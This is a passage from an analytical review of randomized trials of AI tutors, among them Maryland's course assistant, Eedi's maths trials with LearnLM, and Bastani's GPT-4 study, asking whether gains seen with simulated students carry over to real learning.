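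These figures make it hard to blame the assistant's answers. If it had affected only the students who used it, each user would have had to lose about 0.37/0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations to produce the average loss of 0.37, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. To explain the fall in participation, each user would have had to lose 6 standard deviations. The share of users may have differed in the sections behind these two estimates, but it would have to be several times higher to make the numbers plausible. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or much of the gap has another cause. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings on this ground alone.

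He also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had this mode on at the end of term. The others had left it in the default mode, which answers directly. According to Liu and colleagues, 73.8% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant was less like the simulated tutors than Khanmigo was, so the trial gives little evidence about what a tutor that withholds answers would do.

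There seems to be no direct reply to Bartanen, but the original paper already concedes part of his argument. In a passage he quotes, it limits its findings to the assistant as configured in this study and says that they don't establish the effects of more guided AI tutoring. It also says that the wider AI environment should be taken into account. The later version softens one claim in the abstract, which now says that an AI tutor may "reduce" engagement with existing activities, where the October abstract had "displace". This is an improvement, since students who never opened the assistant could not have spent their study time on it. The abstract still doesn't mention the low use of the assistant.

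Access could still have affected non-users in other ways. Students may have taken the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT, which was available to both groups. Instructors who had the assistant may have set fewer online activities or answered fewer questions. Assistant users reported asking their instructors fewer questions than non-users in the same classes did, but this comparison is not randomized. Researchers could investigate by counting the quizzes and assignments each instructor set and comparing the instructors' grades with those they gave in earlier years.

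The trial's reported size also differs between two sources, for unexplained reasons. EDUCAUSE's conference listing *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* describes over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, while the paper analyses 30 instructors and 2,379 students. The larger figures may be early plans. But if instructors dropped out after learning which group they were in, the remaining groups might no longer be comparable.

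The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, commissioned the study and is one of its authors. She told Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the study produced no clear findings. The university is delaying the assistant's wider release until it better understands how to support its use. Rice spoke a week before Bartanen published his criticism.

### Other coursework

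Having a tutor can't lead a simulated student to neglect its reading or skip a discussion. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues could therefore train a tutor that replaces better forms of study, and its reward would not fall. The evidence is mixed on whether AI tutors replace better forms of study for real students.

The Maryland trial is weak evidence that AI conversations replaced other work, because few students used the assistant. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found no such effect. They randomly gave 334 university students either a textbook alone, an AI tutor that became available after some independent reading, or an AI tutor throughout. Students then took an exam and were paid for doing well. Access to the tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Those with unrestricted access did better than those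 who had to read first.

The two studies may both be right, because Fischer and colleagues gave students one exam and a strong reason to prepare for it, whereas a university course competes with other courses and a student's free time. In an introductory marketing course, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a chatbot that, like Maryland's, drew on stored materials. The trial found no significant differences in course interest, confidence or academic performance. None of these experiments tested what happens to a student's work in other courses.

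### Solving the next problem without raising test scores

Maths tutors trained in simulation are usually judged by whether the student can solve a problem right after the conversation. The London company Eedi, whose recorded lessons several of the simulation studies used, has tested with Google DeepMind whether such success leads to better results on a broad test. Eedi's *Launched* describes a planned trial with 1,525 pupils in 10 British secondary schools, with outcomes measured by the standardized test Star Maths. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the trial's registration, explains that most published evaluations rely on user satisfaction or short laboratory tasks.

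In the completed trial, 1,179 pupils practised maths on Eedi for one lesson a week, as The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports. Whenever a pupil got a question wrong, the platform provided one of four kinds of help:

- Eedi's standard written help
- A text chat with an expert human tutor
- A text chat with an AI tutor, with a human approving each interaction
- The same AI tutor with a summary of the pupil's past misconceptions and work habits

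Pupils were randomly assigned one kind of help for the whole trial. After a chat with an AI or human tutor, they answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after the written help. But after 10 weeks, neither kind of tutoring had raised Star Maths scores above those of pupils with the written help. Pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower than the others, probably because they had covered less material in more depth.

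In a simulation that stopped at the follow-up question, the chats would have looked like a clear success. Success on that question is still a real benefit, and the flat test scores don't prove that the pupils learned nothing from the chats. The chats took up only part of ten lessons of 30 to 35 minutes, less than six hours in total. The pupils with written help were also practising maths. Only 916 pupils took both tests, or about 230 per group if the groups were equal. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about √(2/230) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for earlier scores, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Tennessee.

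The summary of the pupil's past work made little difference. Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, thinks this is because the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer. In CURIO, by contrast, the tutor isn't told the one fact about the simulated student that matters, so discovering it helps a lot. The Eedi result shows that extra information about a real pupil can be redundant, but it doesn't show that personalization is useless.

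The first Eedi trial used Google's LearnLM, which had also been tested with simulated students. In the maths environment of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a version of LearnLM raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points, less than an untrained 7-billion-parameter model did. In the Eedi trial, real pupils did slightly better on new problems in later topics with LearnLM under human supervision (66.2%) than with human tutors (60.7%). A small gain with a simulated student is therefore a poor reason to reject a tutor. This doesn't prove that the simulation ranked LearnLM wrongly, because the tasks differed and the trial had no other AI tutor.

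Human supervisors may also have prevented problems that don't arise with simulated students. Eedi reports that 44.3% of the supervisors' edits in the first trial adjusted the pace when the AI's questions frustrated the pupil, and another 19.5% softened its tone. Neither trial tested how pupils would have done without the supervisor.

### Tests without the tutor

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Oreopoulos and Low, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance did not harm exam performance.

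This is a good reason to penalize answer leakage and to distrust the open-book solve rate in the maths environment, since the students with unrestricted GPT-4 would have looked successful during practice. However, a tutor can avoid harming students without teaching them more than ordinary practice does.

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues reviewed more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. Students did better on maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but the effects were mixed once they worked without it. Some of the most favourable results come from tests taken right after the lesson, as in the Harvard physics trial reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Students in that trial learned roughly twice as much with a purpose-built AI tutor as in an active-learning class,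 according to Oreopoulos and Low.

Few of the trials measured learning after a longer delay. Oreopoulos and Low mention a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district in which AI help made pupils more accurate on the next question. On a short test a week later, the gain was small and imprecisely estimated. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the same experiment. Its most encouraging delayed results came when the AI was part of a routine that required pupils to get several answers right in a row. Even these gains were only marginally significant, and they were mostly on material the pupils had practised.

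Researchers have essentially not tested whether the benefits last for months. The Tennessee trial ran long enough to check, but the first year's effect was only 0.02 standard deviations, too small for the researchers to tell how much of it lasted through the summer.

Eedi's next trial, registered as *Bridging the Gap*, runs from September 2026 to June 2027. The AI tutor starts a conversation whenever a pupil gets a question wrong, so pupils do not have to ask for help, which most pupils in Tennessee chose not to do. The main outcome is again Star Maths, this time after a whole school year.
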